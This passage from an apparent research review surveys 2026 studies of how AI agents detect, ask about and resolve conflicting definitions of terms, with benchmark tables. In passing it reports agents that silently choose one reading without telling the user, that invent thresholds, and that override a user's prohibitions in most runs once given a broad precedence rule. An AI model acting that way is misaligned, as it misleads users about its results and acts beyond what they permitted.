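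The invented firm would need to add a rule to the tool that flags any two blocks that define the same term differently, because the existing rules deal mainly with commands, and the definitions of "active customer" aren't commands. The firm would also have to include the data dictionary and the database's column descriptions in the check, because two of the three definitions are outside the prompt. Even then, a text check would miss the conflict if the status column had no description.

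### Testing whether two agents mean the same thing

A different approach is to ignore the written definitions and test how agents apply a word. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, proposed a protocol for this in February 2026. For each term, it works as follows:

1. Both agents see the same sample of cases and decide whether the term applies to each one. They may also give no verdict. A shared log records every answer.
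2. The protocol counts the cases in which both gave a definite verdict (k) and, among those, the contradictions (c).
3. It calculates an upper limit, u, on the true rate of contradiction, to allow for the chance that the sample was lucky.
4. It certifies the term if u is below a chosen threshold and both agents gave definite verdicts often enough.
5. For decisions that matter, the agents then use only certified terms.

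If the agents never contradict each other, the upper limit is

u = z² / (k + z²)

where z is about 1.645 for 95% confidence. To certify a term at a threshold of 5%, the agents need at least 52 cases with definite verdicts and no contradictions.

Suppose one agent in the invented firm uses the purchase rule and another uses the login rule. They must disagree about at least 1,400 of the 10,000 customers. A random sample of 52 customers should therefore contain about seven or more contradictions, enough for the term to fail the test. The test would expose the conflict even if neither agent had seen the other's definition, so it suits cases like the power cut described earlier, where two agents meant different things by "stable".

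In simulations with six colour words, restricting two agents to certified terms cut their disagreement by 72% to 96%. But the 96% figure comes from agents whose word meanings were random. In 95 of 100 of those runs, the protocol correctly certified no words, which left the agents with nothing they could safely discuss.

Schoenegger and colleagues ran a small test on language models, training two versions of a three-billion-parameter model to judge online content differently. Only two of six terms passed, "benign" and "sensitive", and disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6%. With 50 new cases and two terms, 2.6% is no more than three contradictions. The agents also lost "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", the words a content moderator most needs.

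Certificates can also go out of date. When one simulated agent's use of a word changed, disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6% and stayed up until a new round of tests removed the word. Agreement between agents doesn't prove that they are right, since two agents that both count purchases would easily pass the tests even if the manager meant logins.

Within one firm, the protocol is therefore more useful for detecting conflicting definitions than for resolving them, because the firm can give both agents the same definition. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that an organisation loses this power when its agents deal with those of other organisations. A retailer can't edit its supplier's data dictionary, but it can ask the supplier's agent to classify 60 sample orders as "delivered" or not, and compare the answers with its own before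 the two agents start settling invoices.

### What remains for the agent

None of these studies counted a company's conflicts before and after it governed its definitions, so the share that governance removes is unknown. It probably depends on how often people use each term, because settling a definition takes time. Suppose it takes six people a two-hour meeting, or 720 minutes in all, and each question from an agent takes 5 minutes to answer, as before. The meeting then has to prevent 144 questions to save as much time as it took. That would take about three weeks if the firm's agents would otherwise ask about "active customer" ten times every working day, but twelve years if one agent would otherwise ask about "dormant reseller" once a month.

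A sensible firm will therefore govern a few dozen common terms and leave hundreds of rare ones alone. Lefebvre and colleagues advise starting with the data that matters most and adding to the layer over time. Governance should remove nearly all the conflict over common terms in routine reports, as long as the firm also removes the old definitions. The agent will still encounter rare terms and may make up definitions for them, as Claude Opus 4.8 made up a growth formula.

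The agent will also meet users who want something other than the official meaning. If the sales manager asks for a mailing to inactive customers, the layer supplies the 3,800 who have stopped buying, but she may want those who have stopped logging in. As with a rule of precedence, staff who know the official definition will usually mean it, but even a small doubt is worth checking with the user before a mailing.

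The agent's questions and notes can help the firm decide which definitions to settle next. If the agent logs each conflict it finds, with the sources and the difference in the result, the data office can see how often each term comes up. If "active customer" came up 200 times last month and "dormant reseller" once, the office can call a meeting about "active customer" and leave "dormant reseller" to the agent.

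## Whether agents notice that definitions conflict

A firm can't settle every conflict between definitions in advance, so its agents will have to find some themselves. An agent can't ask about or report a conflict it hasn't noticed. Even a rule for which source takes precedence has exceptions that an agent can apply only if it notices that a lower-ranking source disagrees.

To notice a conflict, the agent has to find both definitions, still have both available when it does the work, and see that they give different results. If any step fails, the user gets a number with no note about the conflict, so she can't tell which step failed.

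### When both definitions are in the prompt

The most direct evidence comes from the text-to-SQL benchmark by Sullutrone and colleagues, which has a category for conflicting definitions. The current version, from late 2026, sorts problem questions into eight categories. In three of them nobody could answer the question, because the database lacks the data, a necessary fact or policy is missing, or the question has nothing to do with the database. The other five are ambiguous:

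| Category | Example from a university database | How often models recognised the ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | "Professors and students in engineering", where the professors may or may not be in engineering | At most a quarter of the time |
| Matching words to data | "Email address", when the database has a personal and an institutional one | At most 38% of the time |
| Vague word | "Recent courses" | Usually |
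| Missing fact about the user | "My courses" | Usually |
| Conflicting knowledge | "Performance", defined both as the average grade and as the average weighted by course credits | Usually |

Three large open models wrote questions for 22 databases, and ten rounds of checks removed nearly two thirds of them. The remaining 5,855 include ordinary answerable questions, and each ambiguous question is counted twice, once for each reading. The model being tested is given the question, the structure of the database and any supplied evidence. It can write a query, explain why it can't answer, or ask up to three questions of a simulated user who has one of the two readings in mind. The simulated user answers questions that bear on the ambiguity and refuses irrelevant ones. Two people checked 220 of these exchanges and found that the simulated user had judged about 95% of the questions correctly.

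Sullutrone and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and nine open models with 7 to 125 billion parameters. They first asked each model to classify the questions. The models correctly identified 98% to 99% of the answerable questions, so they rarely flagged a problem where there was none. They also identified 85% to 89% of the unanswerable questions, but classified about half of the ambiguous ones as answerable. The four large open models identified 58% to 59% of the ambiguous questions, and the five smaller ones identified 36% to 42%.

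Conflicting definitions were among the easier cases. The paper says only that models "usually recognize" them, but its other results allow a rough estimate. The test had seven equally common kinds of ambiguous question, counting the two subtypes in each of the table's first two categories. If models recognised about half of all ambiguous questions, but no more than a quarter of the two structural kinds and 38% of the next two, they must have recognised around 70% or more of the remaining three on average. The rate for conflicting definitions, one of those three, could be somewhat lower or higher.

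The test made these conflicts easy to see because the model received both definitions together, as evidence supplied with the question, and only had to compare two sentences. Two pieces of evidence didn't always mean a conflict, since nearly all the answerable questions with evidence included a second, unrelated piece. But no other kind of ambiguous question came with evidence, so a model that suspected an ambiguity had a strong hint about which kind it was. An agent in the invented firm gets neither form of help. The purchase rule is in its instructions, and it sees the login rule only if it opens the data dictionary.

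### What a missed ambiguity costs

Sullutrone and colleagues measured how much asking helps by running the same questions under three conditions, telling the model the correct category in each. The scores are averages over all ambiguous questions in the part of the benchmark built on BIRD, a public collection of databases.

| Condition | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| The model must respond at once | 20.3% |
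| The model may ask the simulated user | 64.6% |
| The model knows the intended meaning from the start | 72.4% |

The first score is lower than it would be if the models had always guessed. When the large open models knew that a question was ambiguous but couldn't ask about it, they declined to answer 58% to 60% of the time, which is reasonable but counts as a failure on the test. The gap between the first two rows therefore exaggerates how much asking helps.

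Most of the difference between the second and third rows came from conversations in which the model asked nothing. When it asked a relevant question and got an answer, its queries scored within about 3 points of those it wrote when it knew the meaning in advance. Models can evidently use an answer well, and most of their lost accuracy comes from not realising that they need one. When the models had to rely on their own classification instead of the correct category, the score with dialogue fell from 64.6% to 53.7%.

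Seeing their own wrong classification also made models less likely to ask. On ambiguous questions that they had classified as answerable, the five smaller models asked 18% of the time when they saw that classification and 45% to 47% of the time when they didn't. The four large models asked 10% of the time when they saw it and 15% to 20% when they didn't. If a developer adds a preliminary check for conflicts, a mistaken "no conflict" may therefore suppress a question that the agent would otherwise have asked.

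However, a model that asks for clarification hasn't always noticed an ambiguity. Without a category label, the smaller models also asked for clarification on 22% to 27% of the answerable questions, compared with 4% to 7% for the large ones. Some of the smaller models' questions on ambiguous tasks probably came from this habit of asking.

For between 34 and 47 of the benchmark's 79 conflicts, the scoring would also have accepted a single query that returned the results under both definitions side by side. Such queries made up at most 0.8% of the models' correct answers in this category, so recognising a conflict seldom led models to show both figures.

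### Why a second model may not help

Sullutrone and colleagues found that models that overlook an ambiguity mostly choose the same reading. A firm is therefore unlikely to catch missed conflicts by giving several models the same question and looking for disagreement.

On 259 ambiguous questions, at least five models each leaned towards one reading when they answered without asking. On average, 94% of those models leaned the same way, compared with the 64% expected if each had picked its reading at random. Models were also less likely to ask when their immediate answers mostly agreed. They answered without asking in 51% of conversations on questions where at least 90% of the immediate answers took the same reading, compared with 22% on the others.

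This result covers all kinds of ambiguity, and the tendency could be weaker when a model can see both written definitions. But it is a serious problem when one model is used to check another. Suppose most models take "inactive" to mean that a customer has stopped logging in. A second model would then confirm the first one's count of 5,200, and the sales manager would feel more confident in a number she hadn't asked for.

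The default reading is right for some users, so Sullutrone and colleagues also counted how often a model answered an ambiguous question correctly for both of two simulated users, who each had a different reading in mind. Models that had to respond immediately did so for at most 0.3% of the questions. Apart from the rare queries that returned both results, nearly every correct answer was correct for one user and wrong for the other. An organisation that tests its agent with only one user could easily miss these errors, particularly if that user shares the models' default reading.

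### When the word looks clear

A conflict is harder to notice if the agent has only one definition, or none, because an ordinary word gives no sign that anything is wrong. The coding benchmark *ClarEval* tests a related problem. GPT-4o rewrote each of 750 programming tasks in three ways, by leaving out the goal, by removing technical conditions, and by replacing a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". The last, called ambiguous terminology, doesn't involve two rival definitions, so the results are only indirect evidence about conflicting definitions.

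In one experiment, GPT-4o had to write code straight from the rewritten task:

| Version of the task | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| With the ambiguity resolved | 89.0% |
| Technical conditions missing | 10.4% |
| Goal missing | 9.8% |
| Vague term | 6.7% |

Vague terms lowered the number of solved problems the most, but only by five or six, since the last three percentages would correspond to 17, 16 and 11 solved problems out of 164. The experiment also measures what happens when a model guesses, not whether it notices that it is guessing. The benchmark's comparison of eleven coding agents, including GPT-5-Coder and Claude Opus 4.1, provides better evidence. Most of them took longest to clarify the tasks with vague terms. The explanation offered is that agents readily detect missing information but struggle to see that a word already in the request is too vague.

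That fits "active customer" well. A request for "inactive customers" is a complete sentence with a familiar word in it, so it doesn't look unfinished the way a request for "customers who" would.

In their first reply, the eleven agents asked about 77% to 87% of the main points they needed to settle, and the paper concludes that detecting ambiguity is largely solved for standard tasks. But all the agents had instructions that encouraged them to seek clarification. The *ConInstruct* results suggest that they would probably ask about fewer of these points if given an ordinary request. Agents were weaker on technical details. GPT-5-Coder, the best of them, identified 66% of the missing conditions in its first reply and had recovered 95% by the end of the conversation. Some of the others found the gaps one at a time, asking about the type of data and realising only after the answer that they also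 needed to know the sort order.

If no source defines a term, a model may make up a definition. In the tests by Sullutrone and colleagues, some questions depended on a fact or policy that nobody had supplied. When models wrote queries for these questions anyway, 64% of the queries relied on a number found in neither the question nor the evidence. One query treated a reputation score of at least 1,000 as the requirement for a "gold badge". Of all the queries for these questions, 78% returned rows, so the user would have seen a plausible result. Similarly, an agent that never opens the data dictionary might invent a 60-day cut-off for "active" and add a fourth definition to the three the firm already has.

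### When the conflict is spread over many files

Agents often work through large collections of documents, sometimes by dividing them among several helpers. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (November 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether agents notice conflicts in such collections. They planted 73 conflicts across the files for 11 due-diligence tasks, in which an agent reviews a company's files and writes a report on anything worrying. For each conflict, they changed a recurring number in some places but not others, so that one document might give a different annual revenue from another.

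These were conflicts between values, not definitions, but the agent's task is much the same because it must find both statements and compare them.

GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under three arrangements. In the first, one agent read the files and wrote the report. In the second, a lead agent could read files and also create "workers", additional agents that read files and report back. In the third, only the workers could read files, so the lead had to rely on their reports. Spending limits were the same throughout.

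| Who read the files | Both figures read by someone | Both figures reached the lead or sole agent | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Lead agent, with workers if it chose | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Workers only | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

Even the best arrangement missed about three quarters of the conflicts. With workers only, the team flagged the least, although it read the most. It lost the most conflicts when workers reported to the lead, passing on both figures for only 35% of the conflicts where they had collectively read both. A worker summarising its files has no reason to mention a revenue figure that looks normal, since it doesn't know that another worker has seen a different one.

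The team's results depended heavily on how the files were divided. When a single worker happened to read both figures, the team flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for one agent working alone on the same cases. When different workers read them, the team flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the lone agent. So delegation can help agents notice conflicts if related documents go to the same worker, but that is difficult to arrange when nobody knows in advance which documents conflict.

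Reading both statements isn't enough either. The lone agent had both figures for half of the conflicts but flagged only about a third of those. The models also failed for different reasons. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna read both figures for 69.9% of the conflicts but flagged only 15.8% of all conflicts, so it needed to compare what it had already read. Claude Haiku 5.5 also flagged 15.8%, but it had read both figures for only 21.2%. It apparently noticed most of the conflicts it came across and would have benefited from reading more.

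Conflicting definitions could be easier or harder to catch than these numbers. They may be easier because an agent that has to count inactive customers has a reason to look up the term, whereas nothing in the due-diligence tasks pointed to the figures that Zhang and colleagues had changed. But two revenue figures for the same year obviously contradict each other, while a definition based on purchases and one based on logins can both seem sensible, and the agent may need to run two queries to see that the counts differ.

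A lead agent can lower the risk by giving every worker the definition to use, or by asking each to quote the definition it found along with its count. If one worker reports "3,800 (no purchase in 90 days)" and another "5,200 (no login in 30 days)", the lead sees both definitions together, which is close to the easy case in which models did well.

### When the agent relies on memory

An agent that thinks it already knows what a term means may not look it up. It then relies on what its model learned in training, and models often recall only one side of a disagreement. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions without letting them search. Each question had at least two answers that the team had traced to web pages and confirmed in independent public sources. For example, some sources say Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910, and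 others say 27 August.

| Model | Gave every documented answer | Gave some but not all | Gave none, or a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |

The strongest models almost always had some knowledge of the subject, but they gave an incomplete account about half the time. Someone who checked an incomplete answer would usually find a source that supported it and might never learn that other sources disagreed. Larger models did better, and so did most models that reasoned before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 14 points from reasoning. But the two smallest Qwen3.5 models gave slightly fewer complete answers when they reasoned, and in some cases a model's reasoning led it to treat one answer as the consensus and leave out the other.

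Pan and colleagues also counted how many pages in their web collection supported each answer. Models were more likely to give both answers when the less common one had more support. The researchers don't know what each model was trained on, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that a widely repeated account can keep models from giving a rarer one. Different models often missed the same answers. Even when the team took the best response from all 32 models for each question, 206 questions had no complete answer.

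The questions are mostly about disagreements over facts, such as dates, prices and vote counts, and the results don't show how often models recall two definitions of a term. The pattern is still a warning for agents, because many business terms have a common meaning on the web and a different one inside a particular firm. A model may have read thousands of pages that define an active user by logins and none of the invented firm's own files. If it relies on memory, it probably won't notice that the firm's instructions or contracts use the term differently.

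### Helping an agent to notice

Whether an agent notices a conflict depends heavily on how it comes across the definitions. Models usually recognise a conflict when both definitions appear beside the question. They do much worse when they have to connect statements from separate files, and worse still when another agent has left one of those statements out of a summary. I expect the best current models to do better than most of those tested here, many of which were small or cheap, but even they can't compare a definition with one in a file they never open.

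The invented firm's agent may not notice the conflict, because its instructions already define "active customer" and it can write a working query without opening the data dictionary. An agent with no definition would have to look for one, and might find two. Similarly, Trinh and colleagues observed that most of the gaps in their benchmark become apparent only as the agent explores the task.

The firm can make conflicts easier to notice by telling the agent to search every source for the key terms before it writes a query, and to list the definitions together. This should work well for the purchase and login rules, because both are written out and use the word "active". The search may miss an entry filed under "live customer", or a rule that appears only in the code of an old report.

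The status flag is also easy to miss if the column has no description. The agent can still count the customers flagged as inactive and compare that number with its own result. If 1,100 customers were flagged and the agent had counted 3,800, it would know that the flag means something else, even if it didn't yet know what.

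## Which definition agents follow when they do not ask

An agent that neither asks about a conflict nor reports it still has to choose a definition, and a firm with a rule of precedence expects it to follow that rule. In experiments from 2026, models often chose on other grounds, such as which text came last, and hardly ever told the user that they had made a choice.

### Position, role and label

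When a model ignores its developer's instructions, it is hard to tell why, because those instructions differ from a user's in several ways at once. They usually come first, arrive in the system message (the part of the prompt reserved for the developer), and may carry a label such as "Operator policy for this deployment." Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (October 2026) varied these features separately in *Position, Role or Label?*. They used 1,080 small tasks, each with up to five incompatible instructions. In one task, the model had to write data for a web service, and five instructions each specified a different way of capitalising the field names. A program checked which instruction each reply followed.

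The researchers kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only its delivery. To measure the effect of position, they sent the two lines in both orders, either in one message or in two. To measure the effect of role, meaning the type of message that carries an instruction, they put the operator's labelled line in either the system message or an ordinary user message. Each label had only one wording, so this comparison measures what the role adds to a label's effect, but not the label's own effect.

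The 14 open models come from three families and have up to 122 billion parameters. The Qwen models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 26 configurations in total. The table shows the range within each family as shares of decided replies, which are those that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

| | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the first of two lines in the same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
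| Followed the first of two lines in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Followed the operator's line, sent first, over a later one | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Change when the operator's line was in the system message, not a user message (tool and file tasks) | −6 to −49 points | −9 to −30 points | −11 to −14 points |
| Flagged or hedged the conflict | 0.1–1.4% | 0.2–1.7% | 2.1–2.9% |

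Within one message, every model mostly followed whichever line came first. Across separate messages, the first line's advantage shrank by 20 to 61 points, and in 16 of the 26 configurations the model usually followed the later message. Only gpt-oss mostly followed an operator's line that came first. This is probably because OpenAI trained it to rank developers above users, although the family has only two models and uses a different chat format.

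The most surprising effect is that of role. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 26 configurations followed the operator's line less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a user message. Role may not be the only cause, because these models' chat formats also put the tool descriptions beside the system message. The drop did not appear in tasks about output format, which had no such tools. In those tasks, gpt-oss followed the line more often when it was in the developer message.

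The two gpt-oss models followed the operator's instruction even less often when it was part of a longer text. For 50 of the tasks, Laddha and colleagues placed each instruction inside realistic prose, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words. This reduced how often the models followed the operator by 15 and 30 points.

Depending on the configuration, between 0.14% and 2.92% of decided replies in the main two-instruction test flagged the conflict or hedged. These figures come from a keyword search, which may have missed unusual phrasings. They also exclude replies that took no action. These made up about a fifth of the gpt-oss models' usable replies, most often because the model requested content it treated as missing.

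In the invented firm, the agent's instructions come first and the data dictionary arrives later, through a tool. If definitions work like these commands, a Qwen agent would usually count logins and report 5,200 inactive customers, while a gpt-oss agent would more often count purchases and report 3,800. If the firm replaced gpt-oss with Qwen, it could see 1,400 more inactive customers without knowing why. Definitions may work differently, because a dictionary entry isn't a command. But the models evidently settle open conflicts differently, even though they mostly share a default reading of ambiguous questions.

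### A definition against the usual meaning

A supplied definition also competes with the word's usual meaning, which no rule of precedence lists. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports on a contest to find tasks at which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One prize-winning task, Redefine, gave a familiar symbol or word a new meaning. A typical item redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. The correct answer is 4, but a model that uses the usual meaning gives 3. In every series of models, the largest did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the series the largest did no better than guessing. The suggested explanation was that larger models had learned the usual meanings more firmly.

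The best current models have largely overcome this. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, November 2026) reports results for newer models on the same 1,244 items. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning in 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in only 63.0%, when guessing would give 50%.

Real documents are harder. Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6 Terra 1,500 questions about commercial contracts, which often narrow the meaning of an ordinary word. One contract uses "Trademarks" for only the names in an attached list, so a distributor who must report misuse of the Trademarks does not have to report a similar name that isn't on the list. Adding the contract's definition raised accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. It corrected 163 of the 320 wrong answers but also turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Flawed questions explain some of these errors, because models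 drafted both the questions and the answer keys, and two checking models both supported the key for only 13 of 20 questions.

The same experiments also tested agents that never saw the definition. On questions about invented companies, GPT-6 Astra was wrong 36.5% of the time about familiar words that the company had redefined, compared with 4.2% for words in their usual sense. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 229 of 761 questions about redefined words wrongly, and for 93 of those it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. An agent that reports the same figure every month may therefore be applying the usual meaning each time rather than the company's. Asking DeepSeek to explain the term first raised its accuracy only from 70% to 71%, while giving it the company's definition raised it to 97%.

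A definition can also lose its effect later in the prompt. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told an older model, Qwen2.5-14B, to treat one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse". The model then tended to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". One ordinary sentence about a mouse, placed after the instruction, reversed this preference. If larger models behave similarly, an email that casually mentions "active users who logged in this week" could weaken a purchase rule given earlier.

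More capable models err in a different way, by reading the expected meaning into a faulty definition. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would reject definitions with an essential part missing. In 78 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both accepted such a definition while reasoning, although at least one model that didn't reason rejected it. For "demand paging", a way of loading data into a computer's memory, Opus restored the missing condition in its reasoning and then marked the incomplete definition as correct. An agent could likewise fill in a condition that a data dictionary entry leaves out on purpose.

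*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in a small test that redefined standard operators in seven logic problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each got six right, and Gemini 3 Pro got five. On one problem, Claude rejected a nonstandard definition of a logic gate outright and used the textbook one.

Models don't always follow what they learned in training. The survey *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites a test in which models adopted incorrect retrieved text over their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time. That test set a single claim against the model's memory. An agent classifying customers or documents often has names and worked examples in its context too.

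### Names and worked examples

Social scientists increasingly use language models to sort texts into categories, and they supply a codebook that defines each category. If the model sorts correctly, it may have applied the definition, or it may have relied on the category's name or copied similar examples. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, separated these possibilities in November 2026 by making them disagree. They used three collections that people had already labelled:

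- CCC, news reports of protests in the United States, with names such as "rally" and "march";
- BFRS, reports of political violence in Pakistan, in 12 categories;
- Manifesto, sentences from party platforms, in 49 policy categories.

The first test moved every definition to a different label and gave no examples. For instance, a text that fitted the definition of a rally might now belong under "march". Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the moved definitions for 10.8% of the protest reports, 12.9% of the violence reports and 3.2% of the platform sentences. It gave the original label for 55.8%, 20.9% and 30.3%, and most of its other answers matched neither. On a smaller sample, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B also gave the original label more often than it followed the moved definition.

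Next they swapped just two categories in each collection, such as "protest" and "rally", keeping the names the same and varying the definitions and examples independently. The scores are weighted F1, an average across categories that gives common ones more weight. A perfect score is 1. Each cell shows the score for Mistral-7B, then Llama-3.3-70B.

| Definitions | Examples | Scored against | Manifesto | CCC | BFRS |
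|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original labels | 0.551 / 0.570 | 0.677 / 0.639 | 0.774 / 0.806 |
| Original | Swapped | Original labels | 0.466 / 0.543 | 0.515 / 0.566 | 0.455 / 0.430 |
| None | Swapped | Original labels | 0.439 / 0.538 | 0.488 / 0.594 | 0.407 / 0.402 |
| Swapped | None | Swapped labels | 0.325 / 0.420 | 0.349 / 0.470 | 0.245 / 0.562 |
| Swapped | Original | Swapped labels | 0.415 / 0.433 | 0.221 / 0.279 | 0.370 / 0.392 |
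| Swapped | Swapped | Swapped labels | 0.529 / 0.563 | 0.567 / 0.597 | 0.739 / 0.793 |

The scores cover every text, including those the swap didn't affect. Only about 18% of the Manifesto sentences belonged to the swapped pair, compared with 87% of the protest reports, so the Manifesto column understates how far the models departed from the new definitions. When Mishra and colleagues instead moved every definition and kept the original examples, Mistral's score against the new definitions fell to between 0.021 and 0.025. Changing the examples to match brought it back to between 0.485 and 0.704.

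Examples therefore had more influence than definitions, and a definition worked well only when the examples agreed with it. Names also had an effect. When the definitions were swapped but the examples were left as they were, replacing the familiar names with neutral identifiers raised Mistral's score on the protest reports from 0.221 to 0.480, but made much less difference for the violence reports.

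Further training on labelled texts made the models more accurate on the original task but did not reliably make them follow definitions. After this training, they returned to the original labels more often in all six combinations of model and collection, by 5 to 29 points.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about a working agent. The models are old and mostly small, and a codebook that defines "rally" under the name "protest" looks like a mistake, which a sensible reader might correct without comment. The warning about examples still applies. If the invented firm adopts the purchase rule but the agent's files still contain old queries that count logins, the agent may copy those queries. Renaming the term to "customers_with_purchase_90d" would also help, because the new name has no familiar meaning that the agent could use instead of the firm's definition.

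### Memory against skill files

Agents increasingly keep notes on a user's past requests and preferences, and they also load skill files, which are developers' instructions for particular jobs. Both can contain a definition, and firms often haven't said which takes priority. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) reports tests of three open models on 52 constructed conflicts between notes and skill files, with each model run several times per conflict. In a factual conflict, for example, the notes list one server for deploying software and the skill file lists another. In a permission conflict, the skill file requires an action that the user has forbidden.

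The table shows how often each model followed the skill file, excluding runs in which the model did not clearly follow one definition. The figure after the arrow is the rate when the prompt also gave skill files absolute precedence.

| Type of conflict | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 52% → 41% | 81% → 87% | 88% → 100% |
| Format of the answer | 39% → 65% | 32% → 83% | 87% → 97% |
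| Procedure | 48% → 36% | 84% → 92% | 94% → 100% |
| Permission | 77% → 92% | 97% → 97% | 28% → 90% |

Without the rule, the models did not consistently follow either the user's memory or the skill file. The Llama models mostly followed the user's memory for the style of their answers, but the larger one followed the skill file for nearly everything else. GPT-OSS-20B usually refused to do what the user had forbidden, while Llama-3.3-70B did it in 97% of runs.

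Factual conflicts are the most similar to conflicting definitions, and in those conflicts, following the skill file more often may partly reflect good judgement. In the server example, the skill file lists the old server as obsolete, which is a reason to prefer the new one. But order also mattered, since moving the unchanged skill file closer to the user's request made all three models follow it more often in factual and procedural conflicts, by 6 to 28 points.

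In 89% of the 1,383 runs, the agent disclosed nothing about the conflict. When it called a tool, it almost never wrote any text. Pandey seems to have recorded only the reply that contained the call, so some agents might have mentioned the conflict in a closing message. That would be too late if the call had already sent the emails.

### Whether stating the order is enough

Supporters of precedence can fairly object that most of these models had no rule to follow. Pandey's added sentence supplied one, and it worked well on the two stronger models. GPT-OSS-20B followed the skill file in every decided factual and procedural run. Llama-3.3-70B improved from 32% to 83% on format, though it still broke the rule in 13% of factual conflicts. The smallest model followed the rule in fewer than half of the factual and procedural runs.

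Laddha and colleagues tested a more general rule by giving each of two instructions a priority number from 1 to 6 and telling the model that the lower number takes precedence. The smallest Qwen models did little better than chance. Step-by-step reasoning helped most of the other models. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, it raised the share in which Qwen3.5-122B chose the right one from 75.7% to 95.4%. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning, reached 98.5% on this measure but followed the rule in only 87.1% of all usable replies, because some followed neither instruction.

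These rates affect how consistent a rule can make reports. If an agent follows the rule in 95% of runs, and each run is independent, it has only a 36% chance of producing 20 daily reports without a lapse. At 98.5%, the chance is about 74%.

Long rankings are harder for agents to follow than short ones. Pandey cites ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 agent tasks with up to 12 levels of priority. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 42.7% of them right and GPT-5.4 got 39.5%, even though GPT-5.4 scores above 99% on ordinary tests with two levels. Newer models may do better, but a firm has good reason to keep its ranking short.

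A broad rule can also do harm. Pandey's sentence was about precedence in general and didn't mention safety, but it made GPT-OSS-20B, which had usually respected the user's prohibitions, override them in 90% of runs. The model also stopped to ask about conflicts less often. The invented firm should therefore limit its rule to definitions, for instance by adding that the rule gives nobody permission to contact customers.

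The rule can also require disclosure. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that followed outdated documentation instead of the existing code. As a remedy, it proposes one sentence telling the agent to follow the code and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. With that sentence, both agents tested reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. The result doesn't cover conflicts the agents missed.

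## What asking gains and what it costs

An agent that asks doesn't have to choose a definition by habit or by its position in the prompt, but somebody has to spend time answering. Several studies from 2026 measured how much better agents do when they get an answer. The largest gains were on HiL-Bench, a benchmark that Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI published in April 2026. An agent can complete its tasks only by asking.

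### How HiL-Bench works

The team took 150 software tasks and 150 text-to-SQL tasks from existing benchmarks and had people add three to five gaps or conflicts, called "blockers", to each task. This produced 1,131 blockers. In 42% of the blockers, a necessary value is missing, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for a "dominance rating" that could refer to several columns.

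The remaining 22% are contradictions. One software task requires the program to show only the strongest confidence rating for each security flaw, and also to keep every rating. A database task is to find patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric. Most of the published examples involve incompatible requirements rather than conflicting definitions, but in both cases the agent can read the two statements and can find nothing that ranks one above the other.

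The agent can ask questions of a simulated colleague, played by the language model Llama-3.3-70B. The model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the exact answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question about two blockers gets an answer to only one.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions in two ways. Question precision is the share of an agent's questions that address a real blocker, and blocker recall is the share of the blockers that it asks about. Ask-F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

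Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each target a different blocker. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. An ordinary average of precision and recall would give 44%, which would reward an agent for asking about everything.

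### The results

Each model tried every task with all the answers supplied, and again with only the option of asking. It passed if at least one of three attempts was correct.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Blocker recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
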